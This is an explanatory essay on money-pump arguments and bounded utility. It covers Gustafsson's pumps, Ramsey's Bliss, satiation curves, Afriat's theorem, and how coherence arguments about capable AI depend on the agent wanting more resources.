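# Money pumps against nearly satiated agents: how bounded utility changes what exploitation costs

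## Money pumps and the resource they are paid in

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent who makes it, that ends with the agent having paid for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. For example, they argue that if someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and this lets a stranger take their money and give nothing back, then something is wrong with those preferences. Since about 2007, writers on artificial intelligence have also used money pumps to predict that a capable machine will end up with consistent preferences, because it will not let anyone exploit it in this way.

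Both uses depend on the payment being a loss to the agent, as it is for most people and most sums. But some agents have little use for another dollar. An agent's utility (a number that represents how much it likes a state of affairs) may be bounded, meaning that it always stays between two finite limits. Or the agent may have a goal that it can meet in full, after which more money does nothing for it. When such an agent hands over a dollar, it may lose almost nothing by its own standards, or nothing at all, which makes it less clear what we can conclude from the pump.

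### The dean and the three contracts

*Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, opens with a story set in 1955. A candidate has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean also has an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the grander title outweighs the slightly lower pay. But the candidate prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large enough to outweigh the title.

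The dean hints that C might be available for a payment. The candidate pays him $20 to exchange A for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. The candidate now holds the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is hinting at C again.

The dean can collect only if the candidate prefers C to A strongly enough that he would still choose C with $20 less over A. The same goes for the second and third trades, which he makes when he is already $20 and then $40 down, so his preferences must also stay the same as he gets poorer. Nor can they change for other reasons along the way, because if he changes his mind about prestige partway through, he is no longer trading in a cycle.

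Gustafsson also gives a leaner version in which the first two swaps are free and the agent pays only once, on the last trade from B back to A. What it gets there is a souring of A: an option that is certainly worse than A in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Call it A−. The pump needs the agent to prefer A− to B, or it won't make the trade. It also needs the agent to prefer A to A−, or the trade has cost it nothing. So the payment has to be small enough to be worth making and large enough to mind. (Gustafsson secures the existence of such a payment with a separate principle, that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin.)

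There is an obvious way out for the candidate, which is to look ahead. In the leaner version, an agent that knows all the offers in advance can see that if it ever holds B, it will go on to pay for A−. The second trade therefore leads from C to A−, and since the agent will plausibly prefer C to a soured A, it takes C and stops there. It has paid nothing. Gustafsson concedes that the standard pump fails against an agent like this, and builds another, the upfront pump, in which the order of the offers does the work:

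1. The agent holds A. It can take A− now, which ends the matter, or refuse and go on.
2. If it refused, it can take B, which ends the matter, or refuse again and go on.
3. If it refused twice, it can swap A for C or keep A.

At the last step the agent would take C, so at the second step it is choosing between B and C, and it would take B. Its choice at the first step is therefore between A− and B. It prefers A−, so it pays immediately for what it already had. If the agent's preferences stay the same when every option improves by a penny, Gustafsson can extend the scheme until the payment passes $1,000,000. Foresight therefore does not always protect an agent from exploitation. Gustafsson also rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that an agent could protect itself by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan, which would leave it with A. He argues that a rational choice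 depends only on what the agent can still reach.

### Preference, utility and the axioms

In arguments about machines, a preference for one thing over another usually means a disposition to choose it when both are on offer. A utility function turns preferences into numbers, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Expected utility extends this to choices whose outcomes are uncertain. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces the idea with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected monetary value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Put utilities in place of pounds, and the agent's own degrees of belief in place of the coin's chances, and the expected utility of an act *a* is

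EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*ₐ),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is how strongly the agent believes that *s* is the actual one, and *s*ₐ is what happens in that state if the agent does *a*.

An agent is coherent here if its preferences over prospects (probability distributions over outcomes) satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence requires that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers a gamble between A and C to B when A is likely enough, and prefers B to the gamble when C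 is likely enough. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences satisfy axioms of this sort chooses as if maximising expected utility.

Utilities have no natural scale. As Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), doubling all of an agent's utilities, or adding a million to each, doesn't change its behaviour. A loss of 0.001 units of utility is therefore meaningful only in comparison with some other difference in utility. If utility is bounded, the loss can be measured as a fraction of the finite distance between the lower and upper bounds.

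The dean's scheme exploits circular preferences, which violate transitivity. Violations of the other axioms need different pumps. For independence, Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox, a pattern of choice that many people show in experiments. They prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1million. Suppose such a person is shown a switch set to the certain million and told that a coin will be tossed. If it lands heads they get nothing, and if it lands tails they get whatever the switch is set to. Before the toss, they are choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, they are choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to move it back.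 Leaving the switch alone would have saved them one penny on heads and two on tails.

Gustafsson holds that there are compelling money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence. For continuity, he has only something close to a money pump. Bales explains that an agent that violates continuity may pay a fixed sum to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which looks odd but isn't a guaranteed loss.

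### From pumps to predictions about AI

The AI version of the argument seems to begin with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on the rational agent of economics textbooks. He explained his reasoning that September in a lecture, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He thought nobody could assume that a machine which evolved in some complicated way would obey a list of axioms, and that a stronger argument was to show that breaking the axioms wastes resources. So he recast them in terms of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. He had physical resources in mind, namely space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work).

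In Omohundro's example, the agent loses resources without anyone exploiting it. Someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley will drive in circles, using up time and fuel. Omohundro also describes a loosely similar real case, a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Had bumpers been common while the species evolved, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. Omohundro argued that evolution removes only the irrational behaviors that circumstances actually penalize, whereas a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for those that nobody has exploited yet.

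Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, says that a machine has an incentive to remove its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", a condition that later retellings tend to drop. The argument therefore works only if the machine would lose more resources by staying incoherent than it would use to fix the incoherence. He also assumed that more resources help with almost any goal. In the 2007 lecture, he considered goals with built-in limits on resource use, but only as a way to keep machines from acquiring too much, and he expected the pressure to acquire more to persist.

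Yudkowsky gives the same argument with pizza. A diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to receive a slice of mushroom but pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. He then accepts a free swap to onion and another to mushroom, so he ends up with his original slice and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because keeping the original slice and the penny would have been strictly better. About AI, he concludes only that if people cannot see a powerful machine defeating itself in some such way, it will look coherent to them in that respect, whatever goes on inside it.

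Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that the diner example "does assume that the agent prefers to have more money rather than less money". For readers who reject that assumption, he points instead to the time spent shuffling slices, which an effective agent should sometimes be able to convert into other things it wants. Counting the time helps against the complaint that the penny merely changes hands, but it doesn't help much with an agent that already has what it wants, because such an agent has nothing to convert the time into.

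Another of his examples shows the same dependence. Robert, a hospital administrator, has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he spends it well, his choices will look as if he had put one consistent dollar price on a life, because any dollar he wastes in one place could have saved lives in another. So the argument applies even to an agent who doesn't value money, as long as money buys what the agent does value. But if Robert's budget covered every life-saving option on his list with millions to spare, he could vastly overpay for a dialysis machine without anyone dying as a result. His spending need not reveal any consistent price, and he would have done nothing wrong by his own standard.

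Bales breaks the AI argument into premises. The first is that each axiom has a money pump, so an agent that violates it can suffer a guaranteed loss. The second is that highly capable AI will not be exploitable in this way, because developers and competition will put great effort into making it competent, and exploitability interferes with competence. Together with the theorem about the axioms, these premises imply that such systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility. He adds a third premise, that knowing this would help anyone predict what the systems will do. Bales thinks the first premise fails as stated, because of continuity. He doubts the second, partly because immunity to pumps may be worth less to a machine than what it would have to give up to get it. The size of the loss also matters to the second premise, since there is little reason to expect anyone to work on preventing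 a guaranteed loss of something the agent barely values.

A different objection concerns the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI safety often cite as proof that an agent must either be representable as maximising expected utility or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Leonard Savage's later one derive a utility function from axioms, and neither is about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem comes closest because it does concern domination, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Yudkowsky replied that money pumps can justify these assumptions. An agent with circular preferences loses three pennies per lap, and where an agent has no preference between two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction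 helps. Thornley did not dispute the loss of the pennies, but answered that the first pump rules out only cycles, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. He added that an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Yudkowsky wanted a concrete example of a powerful agent that was incoherent but not dominated, and the two did not settle the matter. Thornley seems right about what the cited theorems prove, and he does not object to theorems that merely bear on coherence.

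### The measuring stick

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has addressed that assumption more directly than most. He argues that coherence results have content because they measure preferences against a resource, which he calls a "measuring stick of utility". An agent counts as preferring X to Y if it will spend some of the resource to get from Y to X. If it could have reached the same state while spending strictly less, it wasted some of the resource, and its preferences over everything else are inconsistent. This is his answer to the familiar complaint that talk of utility maximisers is empty because any behaviour maximises some utility function, as a rock maximises the utility of sitting still.

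Money can serve as a measuring stick, on his account, because more of it is better, all else equal, and amounts of it add. Likewise, on a literal measuring stick, larger numbers mean greater distances, and distances along a line add.

Wentworth's example is again pizza, with different toppings. Someone pays $1 to go from anchovy to pepperoni, $1 to go from pepperoni to mushroom, and $1 to go from mushroom back to anchovy. No ranking of the toppings can explain this, since each payment is supposed to buy a topping the person prefers, and the last one buys back the topping they started with. Wentworth concludes that either the person has no utility function over toppings (though they might have one over something else, such as the history of their upgrades), or they don't find more money better when the toppings are the same. In the second case, the $3 was no loss, and we can't infer anything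 about their preferences over toppings from the payments.

Gustafsson has a reply to one of the two escapes, in which the agent cares about its history or distinguishes "A, less a payment" from "A, less a payment, when I could have kept A". He treats two outcomes as different only where it is rational to care about the difference, because if agents could divide outcomes as finely as they liked, no sequence of choices could ever count against anyone. That reply doesn't apply to an agent with no use for the $3, since having enough money isn't contrived and doesn't depend on how outcomes are described.

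Wentworth argues against this possibility by appealing to how useful resources generally are. Money and energy serve a very wide range of goals, so a wide range of agents should want them, and a system that wastes them will probably be bad at steering the world toward any particular outcome. He acknowledges that this argument is intuitive, not mathematical. He also leaves open how anyone would recognise a measuring stick in an unfamiliar setting, where nobody has already labelled something a resource. The argument seems fair for agents with a great deal left to do, but it is much weaker for an agent whose goal is nearly met, because a resource is valuable as a means only when there is something left to achieve with it.

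Of the two properties, additivity causes little difficulty. Three payments of $1 leave any agent $3 poorer, whatever its wealth, though it may not mind the third dollar as much as the first, or mind any of them very much. "More is better" is more of a problem because it is a yes-or-no condition. An agent that gains a billionth of its whole range of utility from another dollar satisfies it as fully as one that will starve without the dollar, and a pump will take money from both. The condition can also fail, if another dollar adds nothing to the agent's utility. Between starvation and satiation, the pump collects the same amount of money, but the payments matter less to the agent as it nears satiation. The question is how much of the argument from exploitation to coherence survives as they matter less.

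## How utility flattens: limits, plateaus and bliss points

### Ramsey's Bliss

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. Saving gives up enjoyment now for more of it later, so the answer depends on how much there is still to gain. Ramsey used the name Bliss for the highest rate of enjoyment that a community can obtain by accumulating capital. Once a community reaches that level, more capital would not increase its enjoyment.

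He thought enjoyment might stop rising at some finite amount of capital, either because more capital would bring no further income or leisure, or because people would already enjoy life as much as anyone conceivably could and have no use for more. Or it might rise forever toward a finite limit without ever reaching it. He ruled out a rise to infinity because he thought economic causes alone could never produce one. He did not consider the possibility that having too much could make a community worse off.

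Ramsey judged a plan by its total shortfall from Bliss over all future time. He gave later enjoyment the same weight as earlier enjoyment, because he thought discounting it "ethically indefensible", and he assumed that the community goes on forever. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) explains, enjoyment summed over an endless future may have no finite total to maximise. The shortfalls can have a finite total if they shrink fast enough, and a planner can try to minimise that total.

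Ramsey therefore concluded that the rate of saving, multiplied by the marginal utility of money, should equal the present shortfall from Bliss. John Maynard Keynes showed him a short way to derive this rule. Suppose the community is saving £*z* a year. If it spends one pound more, it will reach every later stage on the way to Bliss 1/*z* of a year late. It therefore gives up 1/*z* of a year at Bliss for 1/*z* of a year at its present rate of enjoyment, and so loses utility equal to the shortfall divided by *z*. On the best plan, that loss equals the marginal utility of the extra pound now.

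Ramsey illustrated the rule with made-up utilities for a family's annual income. An income of £150 gives 2 units, £200 gives 3, £300 gives 4, £500 gives 5, £1,000 gives 6, £2,000 gives 7, and £5,000 gives 8, which is Bliss. A family with £500 should save about £300 and live on £200, which leaves it 5 units short of Bliss. A pound is worth about 1/60 of a unit at that level, so the amount saved times the value of a pound is 300 × 1/60 = 5 units, which equals the shortfall, as the rule requires. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest saving.

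On the same figures, a pound is worth an average of 1/50 of a unit between £150 and £200, and 1/3,000 between £2,000 and £5,000. Taking £20 a year from a family therefore lowers its utility by about 0.4 units in the lower range, by less than 0.01 in the upper range, and not at all well above £5,000.

### Three shapes

Ramsey's utility is a rate of enjoyment per year. Money pumps are simpler to analyze using the utility *u* of an agent's wealth *w*, scaled so that having nothing is 0 and the upper bound is 1. The shortfall is then 1 minus the agent's present expected utility.

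On the first kind of curve, utility keeps rising toward a limit without reaching it, so losing money always lowers an agent's utility, however rich the agent is. The drop can be very small. For example, if *u* = 1 − exp(−*w*/100), where *w* is wealth in dollars, an agent with $1,000 that loses $100 sees its utility fall by about 0.00008, less than a ten-thousandth of the whole range.

Suppose a second agent has utility *u* = *w*/(*w* + 100), which also starts at 0 and rises toward 1. The same fall from $1,000 to $900 lowers its utility by about 0.009, more than a hundred times as much as for the first agent. The loss is larger because this curve approaches its limit more slowly. At $1,000, the first agent is within 0.00005 of its bound, while the second is still 0.09 short. The second would need about $2.2 million to get as close.

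How much an agent minds losing a dollar also depends on more than the shortfall. The value of one more dollar is a hundredth of the shortfall on the exponential curve, and a hundredth of the square of the shortfall on the slower curve. An agent on the exponential curve has 9% of its range still to go when it holds about $240, and one on the slower curve does at $1,000, but a dollar is worth eleven times as much to the first agent.

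The speed of approach also affects whether Ramsey's sum of shortfalls is finite. The economist Sukhamoy Chakravarty pointed out in 1962 that the sum can be infinite, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If an agent starts with nothing and grows $100 richer every year, its yearly shortfalls on the exponential curve add up to about 1.6 over an infinite future. On the slower curve, the shortfalls are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Later economists avoided the problem by comparing running totals. Under this "overtaking" criterion, one plan is at least as good as another if its running total of enjoyment is never lower from some date onward.

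On a plateau, utility rises with wealth up to a certain amount and then stays level. Robert, the hospital administrator, would be on one if he had millions to spare. Suppose an agent has $1,200, and its utility rises in a straight line to 1 at $1,000 and is flat beyond that. It can hand over $20 ten times without losing any utility. The eleventh payment lowers its utility by 0.02, the same amount an agent with $500 would lose by paying $20.

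This assumes that the agent will never need the surplus. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it will face a $300 bill. If it has already lost $100, the bill will leave it with $800 instead of $900, which is 0.1 lower in utility. Losing the $100 therefore lowers its expected utility by 0.001, even though it was on the plateau when it paid. Ramsey thought his most serious omission was the chance that wars and earthquakes would destroy a community's savings. An agent that takes such risks seriously will rarely regard any of its money as pure surplus, so perfectly flat plateaus may be less common than finite goals.

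The third shape has a peak, after which more money is worse. Let *u* = 1 − ((1000 − *w*)/1000)², so that the agent likes $1,000 best. Economists call this amount a bliss point, although Ramsey's Bliss was not a peak of this kind. Losing $10 at the peak lowers utility by 0.0001, while losing $10 at $500 lowers it by about 0.010, a hundred times as much. The drop from the peak grows with the square of the amount lost, so losing $20 there lowers utility by 0.0004 and losing $5 lowers it by only 0.000025. But repeated small losses add up faster than the first one suggests. If the agent starts at the peak and pays $10 ten times, the first payment lowers utility by 0.0001, the tenth lowers it by 0.0019, and all ten lower it by 0.01.

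The following table gives the cost of losing $100 near the top of each curve and well below it.

| Shape | Utility of wealth *w* | Cost near the top | Cost of falling from $200 to $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit, fast approach | 1 − exp(−*w*/100) | 0.00008 (from $1,000) | 0.23 |
| Limit, slow approach | *w*/(*w* + 100) | 0.009 (from $1,000) | 0.17 |
| Plateau | *w*/1000 up to $1,000, then 1 | 0 (from $1,200) | 0.10 |
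| Peak | 1 − ((1000 − *w*)/1000)² | 0.01 (from $1,000) | 0.17 |

All four agents have bounded utility over the amounts in the table, so we can infer very little from boundedness alone about how much a particular payment matters to an agent. Changing the scale of the function can change how much a payment matters, even if the shape stays the same. With *u* = 1 − exp(−*w*/100,000), an agent with $1,000 is far from satiated, because its utility is only about 1% of the upper bound and losing $100 would remove about a tenth of that utility.

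### Throwing the surplus away

If the agent whose utility peaks at $1,000 has $1,100, losing $10 raises its utility by 0.0019. An exploiter who took that $10 by leading it through a cycle of trades would therefore make it better off.

That result depends on the agent being unable to get rid of money. Economists often assume free disposal, meaning that an agent can discard anything it doesn't want at no cost. An agent with free disposal and $1,100 can throw $100 away, so it is as well off as it would be with $1,000. Its utility therefore levels off at $1,000 instead of falling, and another $10 beyond that point makes no difference to it. Free disposal guarantees only that more money is never worse, which is weaker than the non-satiation that a money pump needs.

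Free disposal is a reasonable assumption for money, which is easy to give away. It is less reasonable for heat in a room that is already warm enough, or for water in a flooded field, because getting rid of the excess takes work. Someone who wants to pump an agent that can have too much of a good has to choose carefully what to take as payment, since the agent might pay to have the excess removed.

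In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson thinks that utility functions with level or falling stretches are implausible because they violate stochastic dominance. This principle says that one option is better than another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. But his functions take moral value as their input, and more moral value is better by definition. An agent whose utility has levelled off in money can still obey the principle when it ranks outcomes by its own preferences, since it regards $1,100 and $1,200 as equally good.

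### Not knowing how close the bound is

Unlike the agents discussed so far, an agent may not know how much it already has of what it values. Suppose it wants the universe to contain many happy people, whenever they live, and each additional one adds less to its utility. To tell how much another would add, it would need to know how many there have already been. A contributor to the discussion *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain*, on the online forum LessWrong, worried about this and gave a selfish version too, in which a very long-lived egoist with amnesia wants a happy life but cannot tell how much happiness it has already had.

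Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defends the view that it is better to give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Bounded utility is a common way to resist that view, because a ceiling on utility limits how much a tiny chance can be worth. Resisting the view has drawbacks too. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call theories "timid" if they allow someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

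Wilkinson objects that the right choice today would depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Philosophers first raised this "Egyptology" objection against the view that we should maximise the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how well the Egyptians lived, since they count toward the average. Wilkinson thinks instead that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two options should not change which is better, a principle he calls Background Independence.

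The slower of the two curves violates it. Suppose the utility of *x* happy lives, counting all that ever exist, is *x*/(*x* + 100), and an agent can either add 100 lives for certain or take an even chance of adding 300 or none. If there are no other happy lives, the sure option has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.375, so the agent should take the sure option. If there were already 10,000 happy lives in ancient Egypt, the figures are 0.990196 for the sure option and 0.990242 for the gamble, so the agent should gamble, even though the options add the same numbers of lives as before.

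Wilkinson argues that even a theory that satisfies Background Independence faces a problem if it rejects fanaticism. Suppose that, under the theory, a long-odds gamble is no better than a sure good. If the agent is uncertain enough about the value of past events, and those events are independent of its choice, the gamble combined with the past can still be better than the sure good combined with the past, by stochastic dominance. Yet the agent knows that after years of research into, say, the ancient Indus Valley, it would withdraw that judgment whatever it found. Wilkinson calls this the Indology objection and considers it more serious than the Egyptian one.

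Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, replies that the general principle behind such complaints, separability, cannot be right. Under separability, adding the same background to two options never changes their ranking, even if the background is uncertain. In Wilkinson's retelling of Russell's proof, a game pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Under one option, you play if a coin lands heads and get nothing if it lands tails. Under the other, you play on tails and get nothing on heads. The two options are equally good. Now add a background in which someone far away plays the same game whenever the coin lands heads. With the first option, both of you win or neither does, so the combined payoff is 0 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. With the second option, exactly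 one of you always plays, so the worst half of the cases pay 2 instead of 0 and the rest of the distribution is the same. The second option is now better by stochastic dominance, so adding the background has changed the ranking.

Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must therefore let the background matter sometimes. Russell is unsure whether fanaticism is true and concludes that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange". Wilkinson responds with a weaker principle, which covers only backgrounds that are statistically independent of the choice, as events in ancient Egypt normally are. This principle avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. But he shows that, combined with stochastic dominance, it also implies almost all the verdicts of expected value theory, leaving hardly any room for caution about risk. Someone who thinks that caution is sometimes reasonable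 could see that as a reason to reject the weaker principle too.

The objection has much less force for an agent that wants money. Wilkinson aims his argument at moral value, and he grants that it makes sense for the first dollar or apple to be worth far more than the hundredth. A million dollars in a bank account surely affects how much an agent should mind losing ten dollars, even if the agent has forgotten the account.

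One of the replies in *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* suggests treating this as ordinary uncertainty about outcomes. The agent knows its utility function but not which state of the world it is in, so it averages over the possibilities. This seems right, and it greatly changes how much utility the agent expects to lose by making a payment. Suppose an agent on the fast exponential curve is 99% sure it has $1,000 but thinks there is a 1% chance it has only $100. Losing $100 lowers its utility by 0.00008 if it has $1,000 and by 0.63 if it has $100. The expected loss is about 0.0064, roughly eighty times the loss if it were certain of having $1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of being poor. An agent that is probably close to its bound may therefore still care a good deal about small losses.

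Uncertainty about the future can work the same way. Ramsey noted that inventions might give people new needs and so put Bliss higher than it now appears, and he counted that as a reason to save more. An agent that has run out of uses for its money might keep it in case someone invents a new use for it.

One participant in the same discussion pointed out that an agent trying to do good on a vast scale could have a very large bound, which might be above 10¹⁰⁰ even if the welfare of all ancient Egypt counts as 1 unit. The person who had raised the question hoped that if returns diminish "smoothly and proportionately", past events would shrink the value of all present options by the same factor and leave choices unchanged. This is exactly true of the exponential curve. Adding 10,000 lives to the background multiplies every option's shortfall by the same tiny number, so the certain 100 lives remain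 better than the gamble. It isn't true of *x*/(*x* + 100), as we have seen. The exponential curve is also bounded in both directions only if the total can't fall below zero, because its utility drops without limit on the negative side.

An agent may also be able to notice that it is approaching its limit. A comment on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong post in favour of bounded utility, suggested that the Egyptology objection might matter less in practice when someone adds value a little at a time and can see each addition bringing less. This is plausible for the egoist, who can tell when another pleasure hardly registers. It doesn't help the altruist much, since nobody can find out how many happy people have ever lived by adding one more. Another comment predicted "utility death" for someone who approaches the maximum, in which they care less and less about every new thing. But an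 agent's choices need not change if everything it cares about shrinks in value together, since it will still prefer a tiny improvement to none, and they change only when some things lose value and others do not.

### A model agent

A simple agent illustrates that contrast. It has an amount of money *w* and one of three items, A, B or C. As long as it keeps the same item, it ranks gambles over money by the expected value of *u* = 1 − exp(−*w*/100). But its preferences over the items are cyclic, like those of the professor in the dean's office: it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

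When the agent can swap its item for one it prefers, it has a felt gain, *g*, which is the utility it would give up at that moment to make the swap. Let *g* be the same for all three swaps and at every level of wealth. With wealth *w*, the agent will pay a price *p* for a swap if

*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − *p*) < *g*.

The left side is the utility the agent loses by paying, which shrinks as the agent gets richer. The right side does not change, so a richer agent will pay more dollars for the same swap.

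Because the agent's preferences are cyclic, no single utility function can represent its preferences over money and items together. So *u* describes only its attitude to money, and its shortfall is the gap between its current value of *u* and the upper bound of *u*.

The exponential curve is convenient because an agent that follows it ranks gambles for fixed sums the same way however rich it is, provided it can cover the losses. Growing richer therefore changes only how it trades money against items. But the curve flattens very quickly, so payments seem to reduce utility less than they would on many other bounded curves, and results are worth checking against *w*/(*w* + 100). The assumption that the cycle stays confined to three items and never affects the agent's preferences over money is also substantial.

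## What coherence results assume about wanting more

The model agent always prefers having another dollar, even when the dollar adds almost nothing to its utility. An agent whose utility has completely leveled off is indifferent to the extra dollar. The two may respond almost identically when someone asks them for $20, but one of the central results about consistent choice applies fully to the first agent and not at all to the second.

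### Afriat's theorem

Economists usually can't observe a person's preferences directly, so they infer them from purchases. On occasion *t*, a shopper faces prices *p*ₜ, at which any bundle of goods *x* would cost *p*ₜ · *x*, and buys the bundle *x*ₜ. If *p*ₜ · *x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ · *x*ₛ, the shopper could have afforded *x*ₛ, so economists infer that they like *x*ₜ at least as much. If *x*ₛ was strictly cheaper, economists infer that they like *x*ₜ more. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, these inferences can't form a loop that includes a strict preference. If the shopper likes *x*₁ at least as much as *x*₂, *x*₂ at least as much as *x*₃, and so on down to *x*ₙ, their purchases must not imply that they like *x*ₙ more than *x*₁.

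In 1967 the economist Sidney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function *U* fits it. (A concave function never gets steeper, so extra units never add more than earlier ones did.) To fit the record, *U* must make every purchase the best that the shopper could afford:

*U*(*x*ₜ) ≥ *U*(*x*) whenever *p*ₜ · *x* ≤ *p*ₜ · *x*ₜ.

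The word "increasing" introduces the assumption of non-satiation, which is that the shopper always prefers more to less. Without it, we can set *U* to zero for every bundle. Nothing the shopper could have bought is then better than what they did buy, so this function fits any purchases, and no pattern of buying counts as inconsistent.

In *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) rule out constant utility functions by building non-satiation into the definition of fit, which requires each purchase to be strictly better than any strictly cheaper bundle. The usual justification for this requirement applies only to a shopper who would benefit from a little more of something. If a cheaper bundle had been just as good, that shopper could have bought it, spent the change on a little more, and ended up better off.

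Their opening example has two goods, call them apples and pears. In the first week, apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two apples and one pear.

| | One apple, two pears | Two apples, one pear |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (apples $1, pears $2) | $5 (bought) | $4 |
| Week 2 (apples $2, pears $1) | $4 | $5 (bought) |

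Each week the shopper spent $5 and passed up the other bundle, which cost $4, so we infer that they like each bundle more than the other. This violates GARP. They could have bought the same fruit for $8 instead of $10 by buying each bundle in the other week. A trader who starts with one apple and two pears can collect the difference. In the first week he sells them to the shopper for $5 and buys the other bundle for $4. In the second week he sells that bundle to the shopper for $5 and buys back his original stock for $4.

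But suppose the shopper wants three pieces of fruit, doesn't care which kind, and has no use for a fourth piece or for leftover money. Their utility is the number of pieces, up to a maximum of three. Both purchases reach that maximum, so this function is consistent with what they bought. The shopper could have bought three apples for $3 in the first week, but they would have gained nothing by it.

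Any other concave utility function that fits the shopper's choices must be flat in the same places. The shopper could afford both bundles in both weeks and chose each once, so the two must be equally good. The cheaper bundle was therefore also a best buy each week, and it left a dollar unspent, so no small addition to it would have been an improvement. For a concave function, this is possible only at its maximum. The shopper is therefore either inconsistent or completely satiated, and we can't tell which from the receipts.

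A single bliss point would not explain the purchases. If the shopper liked one and a half of each fruit better than any other bundle, they should have bought it both weeks, since it cost $4.50 each time. More generally, two different bundles can't each be the unique best buy when both are affordable on both occasions. The purchases therefore make sense only if utility is flat over some range of bundles, which neither a peak nor an upper bound guarantees.

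Boundedness alone doesn't change the theorem. If *U* fits a record of purchases, so does 1 − exp(−*U*), which ranks every bundle in the same order, is still increasing and concave, and never reaches 1. So we can't tell from a finite record that passes GARP whether the shopper's utility is bounded. If a record fails GARP, a bound that the shopper's utility approaches but never reaches can't explain the failure.

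Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, use a consequence of Afriat's theorem that makes the same point in numbers. If two purchases are both rational, then there are positive numbers λ₁ and λ₂ such that

λ₁ *p*₁ · (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + λ₂ *p*₂ · (*x*₂ − *x*₁) ≤ 0.

Each λ is the marginal utility of income at that purchase, the utility the shopper would have gained from one more dollar to spend. In the fruit example both differences in cost are $1, so the condition becomes λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0. No two positive numbers satisfy this, however small, but two zeros do.

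### Preferring by a margin

The constant function can fit every purchase because Afriat's theorem starts from purchases and works back to preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* starts from preferences. In one of its examples, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. If cups A, B and C have one, two and three lumps, the drinker prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences are strict, so the drinker can't be indifferent to everything.

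Gustafsson's argument still needs a way to leave the drinker worse off. It relies on a principle he calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, which says that if an agent prefers X to Y, there is a souring X− of X such that the agent prefers X to X− and X− to Y. Without this principle, an agent with cyclic preferences could escape every pump by accepting free swaps and refusing any that cost a penny. The principle rules this out because a rational agent that prefers X to Y must also be willing to swap Y for some soured version of X.

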